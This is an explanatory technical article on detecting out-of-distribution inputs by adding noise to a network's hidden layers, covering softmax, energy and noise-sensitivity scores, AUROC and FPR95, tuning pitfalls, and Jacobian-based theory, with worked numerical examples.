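# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs by injecting noise into a network's layers

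## Out-of-distribution inputs and detectors that read the output

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognizing inputs from a source or class missing from a neural network's training data. Inputs of the kind the network trained on are in-distribution (ID). The simplest detectors reduce the network's output to one number and compare it with a threshold. Others add small random noise to the values inside the network and measure how far the output moves. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the term "OOD detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016), which also proposed the detector that later work still uses as its baseline.

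A standard test case uses two collections of small color images. CIFAR-10 contains photographs in ten classes, six of animals and four of vehicles, and SVHN contains house numbers cropped from street-view photographs. If a classifier trained on CIFAR-10 is given a house number, none of its ten labels is right, but it still outputs ten probabilities that sum to one, and the class with the largest becomes the label. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) gives a real example in which the top probability was 1.0 for a CIFAR-10 photograph and 0.99 for a house number.

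The house number is OOD mainly because of its label. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a widely used benchmark suite, defines a distribution as OOD when the regions that hold nearly all of its probability hold almost none of the training distribution's. For a classifier, the test is whether the input's true label is one of the network's classes. A blurry photograph of a dog is therefore still ID for CIFAR-10, since "dog" is one of the ten classes and the classifier ought to get it right. Researchers use "covariate shift" for a change of appearance under the same label and "semantic shift" for the arrival of a new class.

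The benchmark splits OOD inputs by how closely they resemble the training data. Near-OOD inputs for a CIFAR-10 classifier come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show single objects such as bottles and apples. Far-OOD inputs are house numbers, handwritten digits (MNIST), textures and scenes (Places365). *COOkeD* (2025) describes near-OOD data as differing from the training data only in class, and far-OOD data as also differing in appearance. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses the same near- and far-OOD sets. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not sort datasets by meaning. They sorted them by how badly existing detectors did, so near-OOD inputs for ImageNet are harder to detect by definition.

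### Layers, logits and misplaced confidence

A network of this kind is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, transforms it and passes a new list to the next layer; the numbers it passes on are its activations. Early layers pick up simple patterns such as edges, which familiar and unfamiliar images share, while later layers carry information closer to the classes themselves. The last hidden layer is the penultimate layer. In the CIFAR-10 network that Sun, Guo and Li (2021), in *ReAct*, trained, it has 512 activations. A linear map, z = Wᵀh + b, turns the vector h of penultimate activations into the logits z, one score per class. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

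pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Language models also output logits. *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Pourreza and colleagues, 2026) describes each step of text generation as a classification over the vocabulary, with one logit for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. This classification has hundreds of thousands of classes.

Part of the misplaced confidence comes from the exponential in softmax. If one of ten logits is five points higher than the other nine, which are all equal, its class gets 94% of the probability. A modest difference between logits therefore produces high confidence, whatever caused it. Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average top probability of 91%.

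Training also contributes, because it rewards only features that distinguish the known classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, use the example of a cat-dog classifier that receives an image of an airplane. If the airplane has a feature that separates cats from dogs, the classifier may confidently label it as one of them, although it looks like neither. They also trained a network on airplanes, cats and trucks, then tested it on dogs. Because training had not required the network to separate cats from dogs, the penultimate-layer activations for the two animals largely overlapped. A detector based on distances between those activations scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

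Sun and colleagues found another cause in the activations. In a network trained on ImageNet, average activations were similar across the units of the penultimate layer for ID photographs but much more uneven for OOD photographs, with sharp peaks in some units. The linear map passes these peaks to the logits, where they can look like strong evidence for a class.

Many networks use ReLU units, which leave positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that when almost any input x to such a network is multiplied by a growing factor α, the top probability tends to 1. The network divides its input space into finitely many convex regions and computes a linear function plus a constant in each. Because the regions are convex and finite in number,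 αx eventually enters one and stays there. Inside that region, the gap between the top logit and every other logit grows in proportion to α, which drives the top probability towards 1. The proof requires only that no two classes have identical weights in the region.

Pixel values are bounded, so the theorem does not apply directly to images, but Hein and colleagues also measured confidence on images. The top probability of their CIFAR-10 network averaged 0.949 on CIFAR-10 test images and 0.800 on house numbers, where an even split over the ten classes would give 0.1. Output-based detectors rely on this drop, but many house numbers still get scores that a picture of a dog or a truck might get. The average on CIFAR-100 was 0.764, lower than on house numbers, even though CIFAR-100 images are more like the training data. A network's confidence therefore need not fall as images become less like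 those it was trained on.

### Three scores from one logit vector

An output-based detector scores an input using only the logits or probabilities from one ordinary run through the network, called a forward pass. Three such scores appear often in the literature.

The maximum softmax probability (MSP), the baseline of Hendrycks and Gimpel, is the largest of the pₖ, and a low value suggests an OOD input. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) call this quantity the softmax score in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*. Softmax entropy, H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ, uses all the probabilities. It is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches log K when K classes share it equally, so a high value suggests an OOD input. The energy score, E = −log Σₖ exp(zₖ), is computed from the logits instead of the probabilities, and a high value suggests an OOD input.

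Suppose a network with three classes outputs the logits (4, 1, 0). Their exponentials are 54.60, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 58.32, so the softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. The maximum softmax probability (MSP) is therefore 0.936, the entropy is 0.274 (with natural logarithms) and the energy is −log 58.32 = −4.066. Subtracting 3 from every logit leaves the MSP and entropy unchanged but raises the energy to −1.066.

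| Score | Formula | Logits (4, 1, 0) | Logits (1, −2, −3) | Suggests OOD when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | max pₖ | 0.936 | 0.936 | low |
| Softmax entropy | −Σ pₖ log pₖ | 0.274 | 0.274 | high |
| Energy | −log Σ exp(zₖ) | −4.066 | −1.066 | high |

Softmax depends only on the differences between logits, so the first two scores do not change, while the energy rises by exactly 3. This explains why the house number above had an energy of −7.11 and the CIFAR-10 photograph −11.19, though their top probabilities were almost the same. MSP and energy are related exactly by log MSP = E + max zₖ. In the example, −4.066 + 4 = −0.066, which is the logarithm of 0.936. MSP therefore leaves out the height of the top logit, which is where the two images differed.

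Researchers observe low energy on ID inputs, but the usual training loss does not guarantee it. In the energy paper, Liu and colleagues argue that training lowers the energy because it raises the correct class's logit, which dominates the sum. But the loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's softmax probability, which stays the same if every logit shifts by the same constant. The loss therefore doesn't fix the overall level of the logits, and a particular network could give ID inputs high energy. *TriScore* (2026) identifies the related weakness that some classes generally get larger logits, even when the input provides no stronger evidence for them. To correct for this, it subtracts each class's average logit on ID data before computing the energy.

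Entropy and MSP usually rank inputs similarly, but they can differ. For example, the probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum but entropies of 0.693 and 1.040. In practice the difference seems small. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the softmax output from a uniform distribution, which equals log K − H and so ranks inputs exactly as entropy does. Its detection results correlated highly with those of MSP.

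### Unfamiliar inputs, wrong labels and false answers

All three scores respond to uncertainty about which known label fits, which differs from uncertainty about whether any known label fits. In their critique of OOD detectors, Li and colleagues call the first label uncertainty and the second OOD uncertainty. An ImageNet photograph containing several objects has high label uncertainty but is still ID. In their tests, logit-based detectors separated such photographs from OOD ones only slightly better than chance. The opposite error also occurs, since the networks' uncertainty on a set of striped textures looked just like their uncertainty on ID images.

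Label uncertainty is also useful for catching ID inputs that the network misclassifies. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated this as a separate problem from OOD detection, even though they applied MSP to both. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) ran 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet networks of one architecture. They graded the detectors by AUROC, roughly the chance that a detector correctly ranks a random pair of inputs, one from each of two groups. MSP reached 84.75% at telling correctly classified ID inputs from misclassified ones and 90.72% at telling correctly classified ID inputs from OOD inputs. It reached only 67.70% at telling misclassified ID inputs from OOD inputs, so much of its apparent ability to detect OOD inputs is an ability to detect images that are hard to classify.

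GRAM, a detector that uses statistics of activations from shallow to deep layers, behaved quite differently in the same study. It was at chance (50.03%) at detecting misclassified inputs, and it scored about 89.7% at OOD detection whether or not the network had classified the ID inputs correctly. Information from inside a network can therefore help detect unfamiliar inputs without helping detect errors. A noise-based score also depends on the network's internal layers, but it usually measures the noise's effect at the output, so it could plausibly resemble either detector.

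Improving OOD detection can make a classifier worse at detecting its own errors. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) trained two classifiers on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes patches of one training image into another. The CutMix network was better at flagging handwritten digits as OOD but worse at giving its own mistakes low confidence. They propose using two scores, each with its own threshold, one to decide whether the input is ID and the other to decide whether to trust the label. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods tuned for OOD detection did poorly at catching errors.

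Detectors for language models usually target hallucinations, which Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, describe as responses that sound confident but are incorrect or nonsensical. Liu and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any response outside the set of correct ones. This makes it a property of the answer, whereas being OOD is a property of the input. Because a model can answer an ordinary question falsely, hallucination on this definition looks more like misclassification than like OOD input, and success at detecting false answers does not establish that a detector works on unfamiliar inputs. Liu and colleagues instead stress the resemblance to OOD detection: a classifier that must pick a known label for an unknown object is, in effect, hallucinating. They also list practical obstacles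 to applying OOD methods to language models. Training corpora are often secret or too large to summarize, the vocabulary is huge, and models may choose tokens at random.

Two inputs with the same logits get the same MSP, entropy and energy, even if the network computed those logits differently. The noise test looks for such a difference by running several forward passes, each with fresh random noise added to the activations of a hidden layer, and measuring how much the output changes. One input's logits may vary widely across these passes while the other's barely change. In *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* (2025), Liu and colleagues add noise to roughly the top third of a language model's layers and report that hallucinated responses are more sensitive to it than correct ones. For images, it is harder to predict whether OOD or ID inputs will be more sensitive, and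 experiments that alter the input rather than a hidden layer have given mixed results. In *AdaSCALE*, Regmi (2026) slightly changed a small share of each image's pixels and found that the largest activations shifted more for OOD images. Liang and colleagues slightly changed the whole image in the direction that raises its softmax score, and found that the effect could be stronger on ID images.

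## How noisy runs become a score and how AUROC grades it

The noise test starts by splitting a trained network in two. The layers up to the injection layer form a function F₁ and the remaining layers form F₂, so an ordinary forward pass computes F₂(F₁(x)). Mi, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Dense Regression*, used this split to estimate the errors of networks that sharpen images or judge depth, without retraining them. The same steps give an OOD score for a classifier:

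1. Choose an injection layer l, a noise scale σ and a number of samples K.
2. Compute the activations h = F₁(x) and the clean output z₀ = F₂(h).
3. Draw K noise vectors ε₁, …, ε_K, each with one independent standard normal number per activation.
4. Run the rest of the network on each noisy copy: zₖ = F₂(h + σεₖ).
5. Reduce the K outputs to one number, the noise sensitivity S(x).
6. Flag x as OOD if S(x) is above a threshold λ, or below it if the detector assumes that OOD inputs respond less.

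There are many ways to do the reduction in step 5. In the table below, z̄ is the mean of the noisy logit vectors, pₖ(c) is the probability of class c in noisy run k, and gₖ is the activation vector at some later layer. The subscript 0 marks the clean run. The last two columns apply each formula to two invented inputs, A and B, which have the same clean logits, (4, 1, 0), and two noisy runs each. Input A's noisy logits are (5, 2, 1) and (3, 0, −1), and input B's are (5, 1, 0) and (3, 1, 0). For simplicity, the cosine row uses the logits as g.

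| Reduction | Formula | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit variance | Σₖ ‖zₖ − z̄‖² / (K − 1) | 6 | 2 |
| Mean KL divergence | (1/K) Σₖ Σ_c p₀(c) log(p₀(c) / pₖ(c)) | 0 | 0.031 |
| Label-change rate | share of runs whose top class differs from the clean one | 0 | 0 |
| Cosine distance | 1 − (1/K) Σₖ gₖ·g₀ / (‖gₖ‖ ‖g₀‖) | 0.053 | 0.002 |

Input A is more sensitive than B when measured by logit variance or cosine distance, but less sensitive when measured by KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. This is because A's three logits rise and fall by the same amount, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. The label-change rate is the same for both inputs. With K runs, it has only K + 1 possible values, so with ten runs many inputs may tie at zero.

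For language models, the score can be computed from whole answers. The method in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* generates ten answers to a question and computes entropy from how often each final answer occurs. In its main experiments, the model also picks tokens at random, so the answers would vary somewhat even without noise.

### Where the noise enters and where its effect is measured

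A noise score depends on where the noise is injected, where the response is measured, the strength of the noise and the score direction. Methods that look alike can differ in all four. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to restore images from noisy copies. *DUO* nudges the input image in random directions and measures the response at an inner layer, whereas Mi and colleagues mostly add noise at an inner layer and measure the response at the output.

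| Method | Noise enters | Read-out point | Noise strength | High sensitivity suggests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mi and colleagues | one inner layer, or just after the input | output | σ from 0.01 to 0.5 | a large error |
| Javid and colleagues | input image | one inner layer | steps of length 0.1 | an OOD input |
| *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* | top third of the layers | final answers | uniform between 0 and α, with α from 0.01 to 0.11 | a false answer |

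The "best layer" can therefore mean the best place to add noise or the best place to measure its effect. Javid and colleagues found that measuring at intermediate layers generally worked better than measuring at the output, but they always added the noise at the input. Their result supports measuring at an intermediate layer but gives no reason to add noise there.

Where the score is read out can also affect whether OOD images score higher or lower. With house numbers as the OOD data, the inner layers tested responded more strongly on average to OOD images than to in-distribution ones. At the output of the same network, the difference was close to zero or reversed.

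The noise strengths in the table are in different units. Noise with σ = 0.1 on each of the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 color image forms a vector about 5.5 long, 55 times the length of the steps in *DUO*. Uniform noise between 0 and 0.07 has a standard deviation of only 0.02, but it raises every activation by 0.035 on average.

### Noise strength and fair comparisons between layers

Mi and colleagues argue for noise weak enough to leave the network's predictions roughly intact. Let Z be a noisy prediction, Y the true value and C = |E[Z] − Y| the error of the average noisy prediction. They prove that, for any margin t greater than C,

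P(|Z − Y| ≥ t) ≤ Var(Z) / (t − C)²

Low variance therefore rules out only errors larger than C. Weak noise helps by keeping both C and the variance small. But if the network is consistently wrong, the variance can be tiny while C is large, and the bound then doesn't rule out errors smaller than C. The bound also doesn't determine whether a higher score should indicate an OOD input, because an OOD input has no correct label Y against which to measure an error.

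The simplest option is fixed-scale noise, with the same σ for every input and layer. The alternative is to scale the noise to the activations, either by setting σ for each layer to, say, 5% of that layer's typical activation on ID data, or by setting it separately for each input based on that input's own activations.

When the noise is weak, changing σ for a whole layer doesn't change how inputs rank. The output moves in proportion to σ (the Jacobian approximation), so the variance grows as σ² and every input's score is multiplied by the same factor. This fits a test by Javid and colleagues, in which average AUROC stayed at 0.897 for step lengths of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.15. Scaling the noise by each input's own activations, however, can change the ranking. If two inputs respond equally to fixed noise but one has activations twice as large, its noise is twice as strong and its output variance four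 times as high. A difference in activation size between ID and OOD inputs could thus create or reverse a difference in sensitivity.

Comparing layers at one fixed σ is misleading unless the noise is weak at all of them. Noise of 0.1 is as large as the signal where activations are typically 0.1, but only 1% of it where they are typically 10. The norm of the noise vector also grows with the number of activations, so at the same σ it is about 11 times as large for a layer with 65,536 activations as for one with 512. Noise injected at an early layer passes through more of the network, which may amplify or dampen it.

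The best noise strength can vary a lot depending on which layers receive the noise. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, a 32-layer language model, *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* found that the best α was 0.05 for the upper layers, 0.01 for the middle and lower ones, and 0.005 for all layers at once. A comparison at 0.05 throughout would have favored the upper layers. It is fairer to tune σ for each layer on validation data, or to match the noise's effect across layers, for example by choosing the σ that changes the label of 1% of ID inputs at each layer.

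Scaling α to the activations reduces the need for tuning but may lose some accuracy. In the same paper's tests of another model, Llama-3.2-3B, α was 0.3 times the activation magnitude for all three question sets. On GSM8K, a set of math word problems, this raised AUROC from 76.5% without noise to 79.9%, while a fixed α chosen for GSM8K raised it to 82.7%. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the two approaches were almost equal, at 78.4% and 78.5%.

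### Sampling error and cost

With K noisy runs, S(x) is only an estimate of the input's true sensitivity. If an output has a Gaussian distribution under the noise, the relative standard error of its estimated variance is √(2/(K − 1)). This error is 47% for K = 10 and 25% for K = 32, and reducing it to 10% takes 201 runs.

Errors of this size can hide a real difference. Suppose a single Gaussian output has a true variance of 1 for every ID input and 2 for every OOD input. A detector that knew the exact variances would rank every ID–OOD pair correctly. A detector that estimates them from K runs, with fresh noise for each input, ranks about 84% of pairs correctly at K = 10 and 97% at K = 32. A weak result from ten runs may therefore be due to too few runs rather than a poor signal.

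Summing the variances of several outputs reduces the relative error if the outputs vary independently. With m such outputs of equal variance and K runs, the error falls to √(2/(m(K − 1))), or 16% for nine outputs and ten runs. If the noise moves all the outputs along one shared direction, summing does not reduce the error. In practice the gain from more runs can be small. When Javid and colleagues doubled the number of random directions from 24 to 48, average AUROC rose only from 0.892 to 0.901.

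An improvement that takes less compute is to use the same K noise vectors for every input. If the vectors are unusually long, all the scores rise together and their order changes less than it would with fresh noise. In the example above, if OOD inputs respond to the noise in the same way as ID inputs but √2 times as strongly, shared noise makes their estimated variance exactly twice as high in every sample, and ten runs rank all pairs correctly. Real inputs respond along different directions, so the benefit is smaller. However, an unrepresentative set of shared vectors affects the whole test set. Repeating the test with several sets of noise vectors shows how much the AUROC depends on the choice of vectors.

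Sharing noise across inputs is different from sharing it across layers. The method in *Enhancing Hallucination Detection through Noise Injection* draws new noise for each answer but adds the same vector at every selected layer. Many networks have skip connections, which carry activations past some layers and add them back later, so independent noise from different layers can partly cancel out. For Llama-3.2-3B on GSM8K, AUROC was 82.7% with one shared vector and 80.2% with a separate vector for each layer.

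The amount of computation depends mainly on how much of the network follows the injection layer. F₁ runs once per input. F₂ runs once for the clean output and K more times with noise. If F₂ accounts for a fraction r of the network's computation, the total is equivalent to 1 + Kr forward passes. With K = 32, this is about 33 passes for noise near the input and 7.4 for noise at a layer with 20% of the computation after it. For noise at the penultimate layer, it is barely more than one, because only the final linear map runs again.

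The noisy runs do not depend on one another, so a GPU can process them in parallel. Javid and colleagues need 197 network evaluations per image, 192 of which come from stepping forwards and backwards in each of 32 directions at three levels of image noise. One image still takes only 0.28 seconds. Memory can be a tighter limit than time, and for images of 256 × 256 pixels they cut the number of directions to eight. For a language model, each run generates a whole answer, so ten runs take about as much compute as ten ordinary answers.

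### AUROC, FPR95 and score direction

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This curve plots the share of OOD inputs the detector flags against the share of ID inputs it wrongly flags, as the threshold λ varies. The area equals the probability that a random OOD input scores higher than a random ID input, with ties counting as half. Many papers multiply it by 100.

Suppose four ID inputs score 1, 2, 3 and 5, and four OOD inputs score 2.5, 4, 6 and 7. The OOD score of 2.5 is higher than two of the ID scores, 4 is higher than three, and 6 and 7 are each higher than all four. The OOD input therefore has the higher score in 2 + 3 + 4 + 4 = 13 of the 16 pairs, so AUROC is 13/16, or about 0.81. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so using the standard deviation instead of the variance would give the same result.

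FPR95 measures errors at a single threshold. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of ID inputs, then report the share of OOD inputs it also accepts. Liang and colleagues use the same convention. In the example, the detector must accept all four ID inputs to reach at least 95%, so the threshold must lie just above 5. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs with scores of 2.5 and 4, so FPR95 is 50%.

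The name can also refer to the reverse measure. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD inputs as the positive class and define the measure as the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Read literally, that is the share of ID inputs flagged by mistake when the detector catches 95% of OOD inputs. It is also 50% in the example, but it would rise to 100% if the lowest OOD score were 0.5 instead of 2.5, while the first measure would stay at 50%.

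Reversing the score direction turns an AUROC of a into 1 − a. If low scores suggested OOD inputs in the example, only 3 of the 16 pairs would be in the right order and AUROC would be 0.19. An AUROC well below 0.5 therefore means that the score is useful but its direction should be reversed. An AUROC near 0.5 means that the score barely ranks one group above the other.

One direction may not suit every kind of OOD input. Javid and colleagues also tested reconstruction error, which measures how badly the network restores a noisy image, with a high error suggesting an OOD input. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, AUROC was 0.148 on images of house numbers, so reversing the score would raise it to 0.852. But the original direction gave 0.827 on photographs of celebrities, which reversing would lower to 0.173. Choosing the right direction for this score therefore requires knowing what kind of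 OOD input to expect.

### Choosing settings on the test data

A researcher who tries 12 layers, six noise scales and both directions has 144 versions of the score. Reporting the version with the highest AUROC on the OOD test set makes the method look better than it is. With 100 ID and 100 OOD images, the AUROC of a worthless score varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 0.04. If every version were worthless and the 72 combinations of layer and scale gave independent results, the best of the 144 versions would average about 0.61. Neighboring layers usually give similar results, so the real effect would be smaller, and larger test sets reduce it further.

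The chosen settings may also suit only one OOD dataset, a problem that more test images don't solve. Lee and Kang measured this effect for detectors that use penultimate activations without noise. They tuned each detector on half the images of an OOD dataset and tested it on the other half, then compared the result with tuning on different OOD datasets. Tuning on the same dataset used for testing inflated AUROC by 0.52 points on ImageNet and 1.53 on CIFAR-100 for a detector with one adjustable constant, and by 7.26 and 19.82 points for a linear map fitted to all the activations.

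The results of Javid and colleagues show a similar pattern for the choice of layer. Their detector, which combines sensitivity with reconstruction error, averaged 0.897 over twelve ID–OOD pairs when they chose the read-out layer and image-noise levels from ID data alone. Making these choices with separate images from one OOD dataset raised the average to 0.920. The entire gain came from the four pairs that were tested on that dataset, while the average over the other eight fell by about 0.002.

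Zhang and colleagues point out that several earlier studies, including one by Liang and colleagues, tuned their detectors on test samples. Their own benchmark supplies separate ID and OOD validation images, with the OOD images drawn from classes absent from the test sets. When Lee and Kang tuned their single constant on this kind of validation data, the inflation was almost zero on both benchmarks. The choice of a layer and a noise scale is similarly limited, so separate validation data probably works for it too. Score direction needs more care because a wrong choice reverses the ranking.

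Even this validation data is not entirely independent of the tests. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it consists of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes, while other Tiny ImageNet classes serve as a near-OOD test set. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, also found that tuning detectors on different OOD datasets could change how the detectors ranked. They propose retraining the network without some of its classes and using those classes as OOD data. When Lee and Kang tried this on CIFAR-100, the selected constant varied by a factor of ten depending on which classes they left out.

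## Theory of why the response depends on the input and the layer

Weak noise measures how steep a network's function is around one input. Let h be the activations at the injection layer and F₂ the rest of the network. In a small enough region around h, F₂ is close to linear, so

F₂(h + σε) ≈ F₂(h) + σJε

J is the Jacobian, the matrix whose entry Jᵢⱼ is the derivative of output i with respect to activation j. Output i therefore moves by σ Σⱼ Jᵢⱼεⱼ. The noise numbers εⱼ are independent and have variance 1, so the variance of output i is σ² Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ². Summing over the outputs gives

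total output variance ≈ σ² Σᵢⱼ Jᵢⱼ² = σ²‖J‖_F²

The Frobenius norm ‖J‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of J. Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, derive the same formula for noise added to the input image. The logit variance over K noisy runs estimates this quantity. Differentiation gives it exactly but requires one backward pass per logit, which is fast for ten classes and slow for a thousand.

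### How the Jacobian changes from layer to layer

In a plain ReLU network, each layer k multiplies the previous activations by a weight matrix Aₖ, adds a constant and applies the ReLUs. The penultimate layer is number L − 1, and the final linear map is Wᵀ. By the chain rule, the Jacobian from layer l to the logits is

J = Wᵀ D_{L−1} A_{L−1} ⋯ D_{l+1} A_{l+1}

Each Dₖ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active ReLU in layer k and a 0 for every inactive one. The weights are the same for all inputs, so two inputs can have different Jacobians only if they activate different units. Moving the injection layer one step towards the output removes one A and one D from the product, which removes one source of difference between inputs.

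Injecting the noise one layer later can increase or decrease the response, depending on whether the skipped layer amplified or dampened the noise. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018), in *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, found damping in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They added noise with 10% of the length of a layer's input, and its relative effect shrank rapidly over the following layers. ReLUs contribute to this damping. Postels, Ferroni and colleagues (2019), in *Sampling-free Epistemic Uncertainty Estimation Using Approximated Variance Propagation*, estimate that when weights are roughly symmetric around zero, a ReLU discards a unit's variance about half the time. A small average response doesn't prevent detection, which only requires the response to differ between ID and OOD inputs.

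A network with two ReLUs shows how much the response to noise depends on where the noise is injected. Let the output be y = 2·relu(a₁) + relu(a₂), and let the noise have σ = 0.1, too weak to switch either unit on or off. Input A has (a₁, a₂) = (3, 1) and input B has (−3, 7), so the output without noise is 7 for both.

| Quantity | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|
| Clean output | 7 | 7 |
| Output variance, noise before the ReLUs | 0.05 | 0.01 |
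| Output variance, noise after the ReLUs | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Output variance, noise after the ReLUs at 10% of each activation | 0.37 | 0.49 |

When noise is added before the ReLUs, input A has slopes of 2 and 1, so the variance is 0.01 × (4 + 1) = 0.05. For input B, the first unit is inactive and blocks its share of the noise, so the variance is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01. Noise added after the ReLUs is not blocked, so the response is the same for both inputs. The second row shows that noise can distinguish inputs whose outputs are identical.

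High sensitivity suggests OOD if A is the OOD input, but low sensitivity does if B is, so this arithmetic alone doesn't determine the score direction. The order reverses again in the last row because B's one active unit has a large activation and so gets strong noise. Multiplying activations by random factors has the same effect because it amounts to adding noise in proportion to each activation (Camuto, Willetts and colleagues, 2020, *Explicit Regularisation in Gaussian Noise Injections*).

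In a ReLU network, the linear approximation is exact until the noise switches a unit on or off. If a₁ is 0, noise added before the ReLU switches the first unit on in half the runs, and the unit contributes about 0.014 to the output variance. The approximation gives a contribution of 0 when a₁ is just below zero and 0.04 when it is just above. The Jacobian can therefore predict the response badly for an input that puts many units close to zero.

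### Noise at the penultimate layer

At the penultimate layer no ReLU remains between the noise and the logits. What happens there is a direct calculation, not a published result. With noise, the logits are

Wᵀ(h + σε) + b = z + σWᵀε

The added term does not contain h, so the total logit variance is σ²‖W‖_F² for every input, at any noise strength. All inputs therefore get the same score, and AUROC is 0.5. With a finite number of runs and fresh noise for each input, the variance estimates differ only by chance, and AUROC still averages 0.5.

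By the same formula, each noisy logit vector is the clean one plus a random vector with the same distribution for all inputs. Any other score computed from the noisy logits, such as the label-change rate, the mean KL divergence or the entropy of noisy predictions, therefore depends on the input only through its clean logits, so fixed noise at this layer cannot separate two inputs with the same logits.

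Reading the response after softmax makes it vary between inputs. A small change dz in the logits changes the probabilities by (diag(p) − ppᵀ)dz, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The total variance of the probabilities is then approximately

σ²‖(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ‖_F²

W is fixed, so the input affects the response only through p. With two classes, the standard deviation of p₁ is σ‖w₁ − w₂‖p₁(1 − p₁), where w₁ and w₂ are the classes' weight vectors. The product p₁(1 − p₁) is 0.25 when the larger probability is 0.5, 0.09 when it is 0.9 and 0.0099 when it is 0.99. It falls as the larger probability rises, so the noise score ranks inputs exactly as maximum softmax probability does, and the two have the same AUROC if high sensitivity is treated as a sign of OOD.

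With three or more classes, the rankings can differ. The probabilities (0.5, 0.5, 0) and (0.5, 0.25, 0.25) have the same maximum, but the second has higher entropy. If the three weight vectors have length 1 and are at right angles, the noise variance is 0.25σ² for the first and 0.20σ² for the second, the opposite order to entropy. The noise score might therefore work better or worse than entropy, but it is still a function of the probabilities, so a detector could compute it without injecting noise.

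Scaling the noise to the activations makes the logit variance depend on the input. If the noise has standard deviation σ‖h‖, where ‖h‖ is the length of the activation vector, the logit variance becomes σ²‖h‖²‖W‖_F², and the score ranks inputs by ‖h‖. This can separate ID from OOD inputs, but measuring ‖h‖ directly is simpler and has no sampling error.

A normalization layer between the noise and the linear map is another exception, and one that matters for language models, many of which have such a layer just before the logits. Suppose it rescales h to the fixed length √d, where d is the number of activations. For weak noise the logit variance is then

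σ²(d/‖h‖²)(‖W‖_F² − ‖Wᵀh‖²/‖h‖²)

Doubling every activation leaves the logits unchanged but divides this variance by four. The variance therefore depends on the length of h before normalization, which can't be recovered from the logits, though again a detector could measure that length directly. Batch normalization, which is common in image classifiers, normally uses stored averages at test time. This makes it a fixed linear map, so the tie remains.

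GradNorm, a gradient-based detector, measures how strongly a certain loss would change the last layer's weights. Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) explain in *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?* that this score is the summed size of the penultimate activations multiplied by the distance between the predicted probabilities and an even split. Over six ID–OOD pairs made from MNIST, SVHN and CIFAR-10, the full score averaged an AUROC of 0.906, while the distance alone averaged 0.935. On these small datasets, computing the gradient gave no average advantage over using the output probabilities directly, and the same could turn out to be true of a noise score.

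### Reasons to expect a higher response from OOD inputs

At earlier layers, the response to noise depends on which units are active, and whether it is larger for novel or familiar inputs depends on how training has shaped that pattern. The same difficulty arose in research on gradients. Igoe and colleagues describe one group who expected a larger gradient norm for novel inputs, reasoning that these should demand large changes to the weights. GradNorm is based on the opposite expectation, that the norm is larger for familiar inputs.

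The best-developed argument for higher OOD sensitivity applies to networks trained with noise. Postels and colleagues reason that such a network learns to compensate for the noise on the training data, so that its output stays stable there and nowhere else. Camuto and colleagues derive what training with noise does to the loss. If noise of standard deviation σₖ enters each layer k and the network minimizes half the squared error, the noise on average adds the term

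½ Σₖ σₖ²‖Jₖ‖_F²

plus a remainder of higher-order terms, where Jₖ is the Jacobian from layer k to the output. This is half the variance that a noise test would measure, averaged over the training inputs. Training therefore lowers noise sensitivity directly at those inputs and puts no penalty on it elsewhere.

The argument assumes that the stability does not extend to unfamiliar inputs, which is doubtful because all inputs share the same weights. In the two-unit network, cutting the weight of 2 to 1 would reduce the response of every input that activates the first unit. The penalty creates a gap only if training also changes which units are active, and it cannot create one at the penultimate layer, where the logit Jacobian is the same for all inputs. The penalty is also weaker for classifiers because it contains the factor diag(p) − ppᵀ, which is close to zero once the network is confident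 about a training example.

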